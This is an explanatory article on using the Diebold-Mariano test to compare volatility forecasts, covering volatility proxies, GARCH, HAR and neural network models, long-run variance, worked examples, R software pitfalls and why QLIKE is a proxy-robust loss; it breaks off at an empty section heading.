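# The Diebold-Mariano test for volatility forecasts: QLIKE loss, and comparing neural networks with GARCH

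## What does a volatility forecast predict, and which models make one?

The Diebold-Mariano test is a statistical test of whether two forecasts of the same quantity have the same expected loss, where loss is a number that measures how badly a forecast missed. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published it in 1995. In finance, researchers often apply it to forecasts of volatility, which is how much an asset's price moves up and down. Banks need these forecasts to estimate how much they could lose over the next day, and option traders need them because an option's value depends on how much the underlying price is likely to move. The GARCH family of models has been a standard way to forecast volatility since the 1980s. Neural networks are a newer alternative, and papers that propose one often report a Diebold-Mariano test against an older model. These tests frequently use a loss called QLIKE,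 which penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high.

Volatility is awkward to forecast because nobody ever observes its true value, even afterwards. Unlike rainfall, which a gauge can measure directly, volatility has to be estimated from the day's prices.

### The conditional variance and its proxies

Write $r_t$ for the return on day $t$, the change in the logarithm of the price, in percent. Over one day the average return is so close to zero that researchers usually set it to zero. The conditional variance is then the squared return one should expect, given everything known the evening before (written $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$):

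$$\sigma_t^2 = E[\,r_t^2 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}\,]$$

Volatility is the square root of the conditional variance. A stock with a conditional variance of 4 has a volatility of 2%, and if its returns are normal, it will move by less than 2% on about two days in three.

A day's variance describes the spread of returns the day might have produced, but we observe only one return. That return is $r_t = \sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is a random shock with variance 1, and we cannot recover $\sigma_t$ from $r_t$ alone. A 3% fall could be an ordinary move on a volatile day or a rare move on a calm one. Waiting for more returns does not help much, because the variance changes from day to day.

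Researchers therefore use a volatility proxy, an observable estimate that stands in for the true variance. The simplest is the squared daily return, which is unbiased (right on average) but very noisy. For normally distributed returns, its typical error is 1.4 times the true variance, and on about one day in four it is less than a tenth of the true variance.

Because of that noise, volatility models explained so little of the variation in squared returns that some researchers called them useless. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, fitted a GARCH model to five years of daily exchange rates and forecast the next 260 weekdays. The forecasts explained similarly small shares, 4.7% for the German mark against the dollar and under 3% for the yen. But even an exactly correct GARCH model, with the parameters they had estimated for the mark, would have explained only about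 6%. When they changed the proxy from the squared daily return to the sum of that day's squared five-minute returns, the same forecasts explained 48% of the variation for the mark and 39% for the yen.

That sum is the realized variance. With $m$ returns within the day,

$$RV_t = \sum_{j=1}^{m} r_{t,j}^2$$

where $m$ is 78 for five-minute returns over the six and a half hours of a New York trading day, and 288 for a currency that trades around the clock. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out the noise for a simple case in which prices never jump and the variance stays constant within the day. The mean squared error of realized variance is then $2\sigma_t^4/m$, so it shrinks in proportion to the number of returns.

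Many assets and older periods lack reliable five-minute prices but have recorded daily highs and lows. The range, which is the difference between the logarithms of the high and the low, also carries information about the variance. In Patton's setting, the squared range is on average $4\log 2 \approx 2.77$ times the variance, so dividing it by 2.77 gives an unbiased proxy.

| Proxy | Mean squared error, in units of $\sigma_t^4$ | Typical error, as a share of the true variance |
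|---|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 2.00 | 141% |
| Squared range, rescaled | 0.41 | 64% |
| Realized variance, half-hourly returns | 0.15 | 39% |
| Realized variance, five-minute returns | 0.03 | 16% |

In Andersen and Bollerslev's simulations, where the variance moves during the day and the market never closes, the range was about as accurate as realized variance from two- or three-hour returns. That is eight to twelve returns a day, compared with the five that Patton's figure implies. Either way, the range is much more accurate than the squared return. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, used a refinement by Garman and Klass that adds the opening and closing prices, because their data on S&P 500 stocks were daily.

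These figures hold only approximately in real markets. The factor 2.77 depends on the assumed price process, and *Rough volatility* (2023) found that range-based estimates, though less noisy than squared returns, came out lower than realized volatility. Realized variance is also imperfect, because at very short intervals the price bounces between the buying and selling quotes, which distorts the sum. Pollok (2025) also warns, in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*, that a sum over trading hours leaves out the price movement between the close and the next morning's opening. Such a sum is therefore too low, on average, to be a good proxy for scoring forecasts of the variance of the full close-to-close return.

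### GARCH

Anyone who looks at a chart of daily returns will notice that large moves come in clusters. Robert Engle's ARCH model of 1982 turned this into a forecast by making today's variance depend on recent squared returns, with weights estimated from the data. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation, which gives the model its name. The common version, GARCH(1,1), uses one of each. Writing $h_t$ for the forecast of $\sigma_t^2$,

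$$h_t = \omega + \alpha\, r_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, h_{t-1}$$

Engle, in *GARCH 101*, gives 0.08 and 0.90 as weights of the size that daily data tend to produce. Take those for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with a constant $\omega$ of 0.02. Suppose yesterday's variance was 1 and the price fell by 3%. The new forecast is

$$0.02 + 0.08 \times (-3)^2 + 0.90 \times 1 = 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.90 = 1.64$$

so the predicted volatility rises from 1% to about 1.28%. A rise of 3% would have had exactly the same effect, because the return enters as a square. Engle notes that this is wrong for broad stock indices, where falls predict more volatility than equal rises do, and several asymmetric versions of GARCH exist to deal with it.

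The effect of the shock then fades. With these weights, the average variance is $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta) = 0.02/0.02 = 1$, and with each further day ahead the forecast moves 2% of the remaining distance to that average. The two-day-ahead forecast is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 1.64 \approx 1.63$, and half of the excess is gone after about 34 days. At long horizons the forecast approaches 1, whatever happened yesterday.

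The three parameters are estimated by maximum likelihood. Given trial values and a guess at the first day's variance, the equation generates each later day's variance in turn. A computer searches for the parameter values that make the observed returns most probable, usually assuming that each day's return is normally distributed with that day's variance. The estimation uses no intraday data.

### HAR

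With realized variance in hand, one can forecast it directly. Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, proposed a linear regression on three averages of its own past and called it the heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR. Corsi wrote it for the square root. The version for the variance, which Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, take as their benchmark, is

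$$RV_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 RV_{t-1} + \beta_2 \overline{RV}_{t-1}^{(5)} + \beta_3 \overline{RV}_{t-1}^{(22)} + u_t$$

The bars mark averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days (a week and a month), and $u_t$ is the error. Ordinary least squares gives the coefficients.

Corsi reasoned that different groups of traders respond to volatility on different timescales. Dealers and speculators act within the day, other investors rebalance weekly, and pension funds and insurers move over months. The regression can be useful even if this explanation is wrong. It is equivalent to a regression on each of the past 22 days in which the weights take only three values. Yesterday gets $\beta_1 + \beta_2/5 + \beta_3/22$, each of the four days before it gets $\beta_2/5 + \beta_3/22$, and each of the other seventeen gets $\beta_3/22$. With only four coefficients, the model can imitate the very slow decay of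 volatility's dependence on its past, which standard GARCH models reproduce poorly.

HAR also uses a better measure of yesterday's volatility, the realized variance. A GARCH model fitted to daily returns uses one squared return, the noisy measure in the first row of the table above. But because HAR is a linear regression, its forecasts can be negative. Christensen and colleagues replace any negative forecast with the smallest realized variance in the estimation sample.

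### Neural networks

A neural network for volatility uses recent data to predict the variance or its logarithm. The inputs may be HAR's three averages, as in one of Christensen and colleagues' experiments, or a longer history, such as the 100 past daily volatilities that Cortesi and colleagues used. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. This function lets the forecast depend on the inputs in a non-linear way. The smallest network in Christensen and colleagues' study has two such units between input and output, and the largest has thirty in four layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss on past data. Christensen and colleagues used the average squared difference between forecast and realized variance.

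Training starts from random weights. A network's loss has many valleys, so two runs of the same program on the same data can end in different valleys and give different forecasts, whereas least squares for HAR has a single best answer. The paper *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) attributes some of its worst forecasts to unlucky starts, after which the network failed to learn even that volatility clusters. The remedy was to train the network from three random starts, each set by a number called a seed, and keep the best.

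Cortesi and colleagues trained every network 13 times, and their results show how much the random seed can affect a ranking. When trained with the Adam method, a plain feed-forward network had an average error of 0.5752 on a normalised scale, and a convolutional network, which slides a small filter along the history, had 0.5747. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.0012 and 0.0015, so training each network only once could easily have reversed their order. Christensen and colleagues reduce the effect of the seed by training 100 copies of a network and averaging the forecasts of the ten that did best on data held back for this selection.

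### Estimation windows and out-of-sample evaluation

A flexible model can fit noise in its training data, so researchers judge forecasts out of sample, on days not used to fit the model. Christensen and colleagues had 4,257 days of data for each of 29 large American companies. They used roughly the first 70% for training, the next 10% for validation (choosing settings such as when to stop training), and the last 847 days for testing.

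The forecaster must also decide which past days to use for estimating the model as the test period advances. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the parameters only once, but the forecasts still change daily because new returns enter the formula. Engle does this with a GARCH model estimated on data up to March 23, 2000 and run for the next year and a quarter. A rolling window adds each new day and drops the oldest, so the model is always estimated on the same number of days, such as the last 1,000. An expanding window adds each new day and keeps all the old ones.

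A short sample keeps up with current conditions but gives noisy estimates, while a long one gives steadier estimates that may be out of date. Pollok describes this trade-off for simple averages of squared returns, and it also applies to model parameters. Computing resources can also limit how often a model is re-estimated. Christensen and colleagues re-estimated HAR on a rolling window but trained their networks only once, because they didn't have the computing resources to retrain them.

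### Why a lower average loss is not enough

After the test period, each model has a loss for every day. Even if two forecasts are equally good, meaning that their expected losses are the same, their average losses over 847 days will almost never be equal. Chance then determines which average is lower, and a different 847 days might well have reversed the order. A comparison therefore needs to test whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce.

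The null hypothesis of the Diebold-Mariano test is that two forecasts have equal predictive ability, meaning that the expected difference between their losses is zero. The test computes a p-value from the average difference and an estimate of how much that average varies by chance. The p-value is the probability of an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 means that equally good forecasts would show a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance that the forecasts are equally good.

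The size of a test is how often it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. A test at the 5% level should have a size of 5%, but if the data violate the test's assumptions, the size may be 15%, and many "significant" improvements are then due to luck. Power is how often the test rejects a null hypothesis that is false. It rises with the number of days and with the true gap in accuracy between the forecasts, and falls as the daily differences in loss get noisier.

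When a test has low power, it is risky to treat a failure to reject as proof that two models are equally accurate. Cortesi and colleagues compared all 66 pairs of their twelve combinations of network and training method, and only seven pairs differed significantly in expected error after a correction for the number of tests. They then tested whether the errors in each pair were the same to within a stated margin. No pairs passed with a margin of 0.001, 31 passed with 0.005, and 45 passed with 0.010. So for many pairs, the data could not establish either a difference or a close match.

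Random error in the volatility proxy makes each day's losses noisier, so a comparison based on squared daily returns generally needs many more days to detect the same true difference in forecast accuracy than one based on five-minute realized variance.

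## How does the Diebold-Mariano test decide between two forecasts?

Diebold and Mariano wrote their paper in the summer of 1991, while Diebold was visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. *Econometrica* took a long time to referee it and then rejected it with a quarter-page report. Diebold recalls in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012) that the report expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published the paper in 1995. *Econometrica* published an extension of the test the following year, and by August 2012 the original paper had more than 3,000 citations on Google Scholar.

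The Diebold-Mariano test is less restrictive than earlier tests of forecast accuracy. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991), the discussion-paper version, allows a wide range of loss functions, including asymmetric ones such as QLIKE. The forecast errors may be non-normal, have a non-zero average and depend on earlier errors. The two forecasts' errors may also be correlated, which matters for volatility because competing forecasts tend to err at the same time. If a surprise announcement doubles the day's variance, a GARCH forecast and a neural network's forecast will probably both be too low.

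The test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so the forecasts could come from a GARCH model, a survey or a bank's secret formula. Diebold later objected when researchers used the test to compare models instead of forecasts.

### The loss differential

On day $t$, let $RV_t$ be the volatility proxy, $h_{1,t}$ and $h_{2,t}$ the two variance forecasts, and $L$ the loss function. The loss differential is

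$$d_t = L(RV_t, h_{1,t}) - L(RV_t, h_{2,t})$$

In the invented example below, forecast 1 comes from a GARCH model and forecast 2 from a neural network. The loss is QLIKE, which equals $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the realized variance divided by the forecast.

| Day | Realized variance | GARCH forecast | Network forecast | GARCH loss | Network loss | $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
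| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.307 | 0.130 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.193 | 0.316 | −0.123 |

The network does better on the first two days and GARCH does better on the third, with an average differential of 0.026. The rest of the test uses only the last column.

The null hypothesis, $E(d_t) = 0$, is that the mean loss differential is zero, so a forecast can have the lower loss on most days and still be worse on average. Suppose a network's loss is 0.02 lower than GARCH's on nine days out of ten and 0.30 higher on the tenth. Its average advantage is $0.9 \times 0.02 - 0.1 \times 0.30 = -0.012$, so GARCH has the lower expected loss. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, describe a sign test of whether the median differential is zero, which counts the days on which $d_t$ is positive. In this example, the sign test would favour the network.

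### The long-run variance and the test statistic

Over $T$ test days, the average differential is $\bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t$. Whether this average is far from zero depends on how much it would vary across test periods. If the daily differentials were independent with variance $\gamma_0$, the variance of their mean would be $\gamma_0/T$.

Differentials on neighbouring days are often correlated, though. If volatility jumps and one model adjusts more slowly than the other, the slower model may lose for several days in a row. Because those losses partly reflect a single event, they provide less evidence than losses on the same number of unrelated days would.

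Write $\gamma_j$ for the covariance between differentials $j$ days apart. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, and there are $T - j$ pairs of days that lie $j$ days apart, each of which enters twice. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{T}\right)\gamma_j\right]$$

When $T$ is large and the covariances die out, $1 - j/T$ is close to 1 for every $j$ that matters. The bracket then approaches the long-run variance

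$$V = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j$$

Diebold and Lopez equivalently write $V$ as $2\pi$ times the spectral density of the differential at frequency zero. They warn that the correction for autocorrelation can be large even when the autocorrelation is weak, because the terms add up across lags. If the autocorrelation is 0.05 at each of the first 20 lags and zero afterwards, then $V = (1 + 2 \times 20 \times 0.05)\,\gamma_0 = 3\gamma_0$. Ignoring the autocorrelation would then inflate the test statistic by a factor of about 1.7.

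The researcher has to estimate $V$ from the same $T$ days. Adding up all the sample autocovariances does not work, because they use deviations from the sample mean, and the total in the formula is then always exactly zero. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, the description of an R package for these tests, give the general form of the usual solution:

$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1} k\!\left(\frac{j}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_j$$

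The function $k$ sets the weight of each lag, and the bandwidth $M$ determines how many lags count. Both choices can change the p-value, as can corrections for short samples. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is then

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V / T}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the test period is long, this ratio is approximately standard normal by a central limit theorem, even when the daily differentials are far from normal. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects when $DM$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The p-value is $2\,[1 - \Phi(|DM|)]$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

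### A worked example

In a hypothetical test period of 1,000 days, about four years of trading, GARCH has an average QLIKE of 0.300 and the network has 0.285. The mean differential is $\bar d = 0.015$, so the network's average loss is 5% lower. The standard deviation of the daily differentials is 0.2.

If the days are independent, the standard error of the mean is $0.2/\sqrt{1000} = 0.0063$, and

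$$DM = \frac{0.015}{0.0063} = 2.37$$

The p-value is 0.018, and the network's advantage looks significant.

Now suppose that the autocorrelations decay as powers of 0.3, so that they are 0.3 at one day, 0.09 at two days, 0.027 at three, and so on. Their sum is $0.3/(1-0.3) = 0.43$. The long-run variance is therefore $1 + 2 \times 0.43 = 1.86$ times the ordinary variance, and the standard error rises to 0.0086:

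$$DM = \frac{0.015}{0.0086} = 1.74$$

The p-value is now 0.082, so the test no longer rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. The average gain has not changed, but the 1,000 correlated days give an estimate of the mean only about as precise as 540 independent days would.

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats the loss differential as the return on an investment, the switch from a benchmark to a new model. If the differentials are uncorrelated, $DM$ equals $\sqrt{T}$ times the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. In the example, the Sharpe ratio is $0.015/0.2 = 0.075$, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1000} = 31.6$ gives 2.37 again. A small, steady gain can therefore be more significant than a large, erratic one, and quadrupling the number of days doubles the statistic if the ratio stays the same.

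### The assumption and how to check it

Diebold makes a single assumption, and it concerns the loss differential directly. The differential must be covariance stationary, which means that its mean, its variance and its covariances stay the same throughout the test period, and its variance must be positive and finite:

$$E(d_t) = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(d_t, d_{t-j}) = \gamma_j, \qquad 0 < \gamma_0 < \infty$$

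The normal limit requires slightly more than this. Diebold and Lopez also require short memory, meaning that the autocovariances die out fast enough to have a finite sum, and Shin and Schor require the long-run variance to be positive.

Financial markets change, so it may seem unlikely that any series of losses would meet these conditions. Diebold concedes that the assumption is probably never exactly true but argues that it is often a useful approximation. One reason is that the two losses need not be stationary as long as their difference is. Suppose that each loss is the sum of a common part, which wanders without limit, and a stable part of its own:

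$$L_{1,t} = c_t + \varepsilon_{1,t}, \qquad L_{2,t} = c_t + \varepsilon_{2,t}$$

Then $d_t = \varepsilon_{1,t} - \varepsilon_{2,t}$, because the wandering part common to both losses cancels. It cancels only if it is added to both losses. If turbulence instead doubles both losses, it also doubles their difference.

Diebold's other reason is that forecasters try to leave no predictable pattern in their errors, and an error series that drifted permanently would have a very obvious one. That is less reassuring when one of the forecasts is poor. In the end he regards the assumption as something to check with data, and he suggests several ways to do it:

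- Plot the loss differential over time.
- Look at its autocorrelations and its spectrum, which shows how much of the variation comes from slow and fast cycles.
- Test for a unit root, which would mean that shocks to the differential never fade.
- Test for trends and for structural breaks, where the behaviour of the series changes at some date.

For daily volatility forecasts, a plot of the running total of $d_t$ is often easier to read than the noisy series. A steady advantage for one forecast appears as a roughly straight slope. If the slope reverses, the other forecast has started to do better, and a sudden step means that one or two days account for much of the result.

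An apparent break does not always violate the assumption. Diebold points out that a series can switch between regimes and still be stationary if the switching follows a stable pattern. For example, a network might do better in turbulent markets and worse in calm ones, with both kinds of market returning regularly over a long test period.

If the mean differential shifts over time, the usual test rejects too rarely. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) studies two forecasts that are equally accurate on average but are each more accurate in some periods. During these periods, the differentials stay on one side of their overall mean for a long time. These long runs show up as autocorrelation in the estimate of $V$, so the standard error is too large. As the test period grows, the test's size falls to zero instead of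 staying at 5%, and its power to detect a small average difference is also lower.

### The test as a regression

The Diebold-Mariano test is also a regression of the loss differential on a constant:

$$d_t = \mu + u_t$$

The least-squares estimate of $\mu$ is $\bar d$. The default standard errors in regression software are based on the assumption that the errors $u_t$ are uncorrelated, and would give a t-statistic of 2.37 in the worked example. With standard errors that are robust to heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation (usually called HAC standard errors), the t-statistic is the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Any package that offers HAC standard errors can therefore run the test, though the small-sample details vary between programs.

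The regression form also makes it possible to ask when one forecast is better. Diebold gives the example of adding a variable for the state of the business cycle. For volatility, one could use a variable $z_{t-1}$ that equals 1 if yesterday was turbulent, by some rule fixed in advance, and 0 otherwise:

$$d_t = a + b\,z_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $a$ is the expected differential after a calm day and $a + b$ is that after a turbulent one. Suppose a fifth of the days are turbulent, and the network has an advantage of 0.075 after those days and none after the others. Its average advantage is $0.2 \times 0.075 = 0.015$, as in the worked example. The regression on a constant would estimate only that average. The longer regression would estimate the advantage after each kind of day, which could help a risk manager decide when to use the network.

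### Signs and one-sided tests

The sign of the statistic depends on which loss is subtracted from the other, and authors differ. Goulet Coulombe subtracts the new model's loss from the benchmark's, so a positive value favours the new model. Sitaula and Opitz (2026) do the reverse in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, subtracting the benchmark's loss from that of their neural networks, so a positive value favours the benchmark. Readers cannot tell which forecast did better from a statistic of −2.1 unless they know the order of subtraction.

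A two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test checks only for a difference in a direction chosen beforehand, such as the network having the lower expected loss. With GARCH as forecast 1, this alternative hypothesis is $E(d_t) > 0$, and the test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when $DM$ exceeds 1.645. The two-sided test requires $|DM|$ to exceed 1.96. In the worked example, the statistic of 1.74 has a one-sided p-value of 0.041, half the two-sided 0.082, so it is significant at the 5% level only in the one-sided test.

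The smaller p-value from a one-sided test is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results. Someone who looks at the sign of $\bar d$ and then runs the matching one-sided test will reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time, not 5%. A one-sided test in favour of the network also cannot show that GARCH is significantly better. A two-sided test is safer for a new model that could easily turn out worse than the benchmark.

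### Software that takes forecast errors

Many people run the test with `dm.test` in R's `forecast` package. According to its documentation, *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy* by Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev, the function takes two series of forecast errors and a power, usually 1 or 2. The loss is the absolute error raised to that power, so 1 gives absolute error and 2 gives squared error.

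QLIKE does not fit this design because it depends on the ratio of the realized variance to the forecast, which cannot be calculated from the error alone. If the forecast is 1 and the realized variance is 2, the error is 1 and the QLIKE loss is 0.307. If the forecast is 10 and the realized variance is 11, the error is again 1, but the QLIKE loss is 0.005.

The program gives no warning, because it cannot detect which loss the user intended. If a researcher enters the differences between realized variance and each forecast, the program returns a p-value for squared error by default. If the results table lists average QLIKE next to that p-value, the p-value does not test the difference in QLIKE, and the forecast with the lower QLIKE may have the higher squared error.

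The remedy is to compute both QLIKE series first, subtract one from the other, and test the mean of the result. In R this takes a few lines:

```r
qlike <- function(rv, h) rv / h - log(rv / h) - 1
d     <- qlike(rv, h_garch) - qlike(rv, h_network)
fit   <- lm(d ~ 1)
lmtest::coeftest(fit, vcov = sandwich::NeweyWest(fit, lag = 10, prewhite = FALSE))
```

The ten lags in the last line are only an illustration. The functions in Shin and Schor's package also take the loss differential itself, so they work with any loss. `dm.test` gives the right answer if the two QLIKE series are entered in place of the errors and the power is set to 1, because QLIKE is never negative and taking absolute values leaves it unchanged. With the default power of 2, the function would square the losses.

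Even with the right losses, the default forecast horizon of one day can produce the wrong test statistic. `dm.test` implements a version of the test with a small-sample correction that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published in 1997. As Shin and Schor explain, its estimate of the long-run variance includes autocovariances only up to one lag less than the horizon, because the errors of an optimal forecast should not be correlated beyond that point. At a horizon of one day it includes none, so the estimate is the sample variance. In the worked example, this would give a significant statistic of 2.37, although the differentials are correlated and the correct figure is 1.74.

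### When the test does not reject

When the test does not reject, a confidence interval shows which differences in expected loss are compatible with the data. In the worked example, a 95% interval for the expected differential that accounts for autocorrelation runs from −0.002 to 0.032. The network's expected loss could therefore be anywhere from about 0.6% higher to almost 11% lower, relative to GARCH's average loss of 0.300.

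If the true advantage were 0.015, a test at the 5% level on 1,000 such days would detect it only about 41% of the time. Raising the power to 80% would require about 2,600 days, or more than ten years of trading.

Sitaula and Opitz had the same problem forecasting the closing level of the S&P 500 index. They compared averages of ten neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's. Over 966 days, the average for one type of network had a mean squared error 79.5 squared points higher than the naive forecast's, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 1.35 and a p-value of 0.178. For the other type, the difference was 58.5, the statistic 1.15 and the p-value 0.250. They attribute the failure to reject equal accuracy to a lack of power and do not conclude that the networks match the naive forecast.

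Their figures support that reading. For the first type, the implied standard error is about 59, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −36 to 195 for the difference in mean squared error. The naive forecast's mean squared error is about 2,826, so the networks' expected squared error could be anywhere from about 1% lower to 7% higher. The result still provides no evidence that the networks improve on the naive forecast, and without such evidence there is little reason to choose a more complicated model. Showing that the forecasts are practically equal would require a test against a stated margin, like that of Cortesi and colleagues.

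The test can also fail to reject because each forecast is better part of the time. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) note in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* that the standard test has no power when gains and losses cancel over the full sample. They propose a test based on averages over short moving windows and apply it to economic forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The professionals typically beat simple statistical methods in recessions, which tend to be short, and did about as well as those methods in quieter times. A test on the full-period average can easily miss such an advantage.

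## Why are variance forecasts scored with QLIKE?

The Diebold-Mariano test accepts almost any loss function, but some reasonable-looking choices can rank volatility forecasts wrongly. Researchers can't observe the true variance $\sigma_t^2$, so they compare each forecast with a proxy, and noise in the proxy can change which forecast has the lower expected loss. With some loss functions, a forecast that is a third too low has a lower expected loss than the true variance.

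A longer test period does not fix this, because the error is in the expected loss itself. With more days, the test becomes more likely to find the worse forecast significantly better.

### How noise in the proxy changes the best forecast

Researchers often worry that a few very volatile days will dominate the average squared error. One common response is to take square roots first, so that the loss compares volatilities instead of variances. With the squared return as the proxy, the loss is $(|r_t| - \sqrt{h})^2$. Its expected value, given what is known the evening before, is

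$$E\left[(|r_t| - \sqrt{h})^2\right] = \sigma_t^2 - 2\sqrt{h}\,E|r_t| + h$$

This is lowest when $\sqrt{h} = E|r_t|$. For a normal return, $E|r_t| = \sigma_t\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma_t$, so the best forecast is

$$h^* = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma_t^2 \approx 0.64\,\sigma_t^2$$

The squared return is an unbiased proxy for the variance, but its square root is on average only about 80% of the volatility when returns are normal. Squared error on volatility therefore favors forecasts that are too low. If the true variance is 1, the exact forecast has an expected loss of 0.404, while a forecast of 0.64 has an expected loss of 0.363, or 10% less.

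In a 2007 revision of the paper, Patton worked out the best forecast under each of nine losses from the volatility literature. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the final version in 2011. The table gives each best forecast as a multiple of the true variance, where $y$ is the proxy. The t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the normal, as real returns do.

| Loss | Squared return, normal | Squared return, t(6) | 13 intraday returns | 78 intraday returns |
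|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, $(y-h)^2$, and QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Squared error of standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Squared proportional error, $(y/h-1)^2$ | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Absolute error of variances, logarithms or standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Absolute proportional error, $\lvert y/h-1\rvert$ | 2.36 | 2.73 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

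Forecasting the median of the proxy $y$, instead of its mean, minimizes expected absolute error. Squared returns are very skewed, and for normal returns their median is about 0.45 times the variance. Expected squared proportional error is minimized by forecasting $E(y^2)/E(y)$, which for normal returns is $3\sigma_t^4/\sigma_t^2 = 3\sigma_t^2$. Patton argues that such distortions explain why many earlier studies found that the best volatility model changed with the loss function.

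In Patton's calculation, which assumes that the variance stays constant within the day, using realized variance from 78 five-minute returns removes almost all of the distortion. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, simulated more realistic prices. The results hardly changed in two models where the variance drifts slowly. In a third model, where the variance can spike within the day, the best forecast under squared error of standard deviations was 0.62 times the target, even with five-minute returns. Under squared proportional error, it was 6.70 times the target.

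Sampling returns more often does not fix this problem. As the number of returns grows, realized variance approaches the variance that accumulated during the day, provided prices don't jump. But that variance is still uncertain the evening before, when the forecast is made, so the average of its square root is below the square root of its average.

These losses remain in use. *Forecasting Global Equity Volatility* (2026) uses squared error on the volatility scale as its main loss and QLIKE as a secondary one, and *Weekend Crypto Volatility and Monday Market Risk* (2026) reports the root of the same squared error alongside QLIKE. This can be legitimate. As Patton points out, if such a loss matches how much forecast errors harm a user, that user should want the forecast that is best under that loss, even though it isn't the conditional variance.

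### Which losses keep the right ranking

Patton calls a loss function robust if replacing the true variance with any conditionally unbiased proxy never changes how two forecasts rank by expected loss. A proxy $y_t$ is conditionally unbiased if $E[y_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = \sigma_t^2$, so it must match the true variance on average after calm days and after turbulent ones, not just over the whole sample.

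Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, gave a sufficient condition: the second derivative of the loss with respect to the proxy must not depend on the forecast. Patton's theorem describes every loss that qualifies. Under some technical conditions, such as smoothness, a loss is proxy-robust if and only if it has the form

$$L(y, h) = \tilde C(h) + B(y) + C(h)\,(y - h)$$

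Here $C$ is a strictly decreasing function, $\tilde C$ is its antiderivative, and $B$ depends only on the proxy.

It is easy to see why these losses work. When we subtract the loss of one forecast from that of another, $B(y)$ cancels and the differential is a straight line in $y$:

$$d = \left[C(h_1) - C(h_2)\right] y + \text{terms that depend only on the forecasts}$$

The expected value of a linear function of $y$ depends only on the mean of $y$. Replacing $\sigma_t^2$ with an unbiased proxy, however noisy, therefore leaves the expected differential and the null hypothesis of equal predictive ability unchanged.

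Showing that no other losses work is harder, but the idea is simple. The true variance has the lowest possible loss when the loss uses the true variance, so under a robust loss it must also be the best forecast when the loss uses a proxy. The average slope of the loss, $E[\partial L/\partial h]$, must then be zero at $h = \sigma_t^2$ for every distribution of the proxy with that mean. If the slope were a curved function of $y$, spreading the proxy more widely around the same mean could push the average slope away from zero. So the slope has to be a straight line in $y$ that crosses zero at $y = h$:

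$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = C'(h)\,(y - h)$$

A negative $C'$ makes this point a minimum, and integrating gives the formula in the theorem.

With a robust loss, noise in the variance proxy doesn't change the expected difference between two forecasts' losses, but it does change the level of each loss. Suppose the true variance is 1, and we compare a forecast of 1.2 with the exact forecast under squared error. If the proxy is the squared daily return, the expected losses are 2.04 and 2.00, so the exact forecast looks only 2% better. If the proxy is built from 78 intraday returns, the losses are 0.066 and 0.026, so the exact forecast looks 61% better, although the difference is still 0.04. Percentage improvements from studies that use different proxies are therefore not comparable.

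### The family that contains squared error and QLIKE

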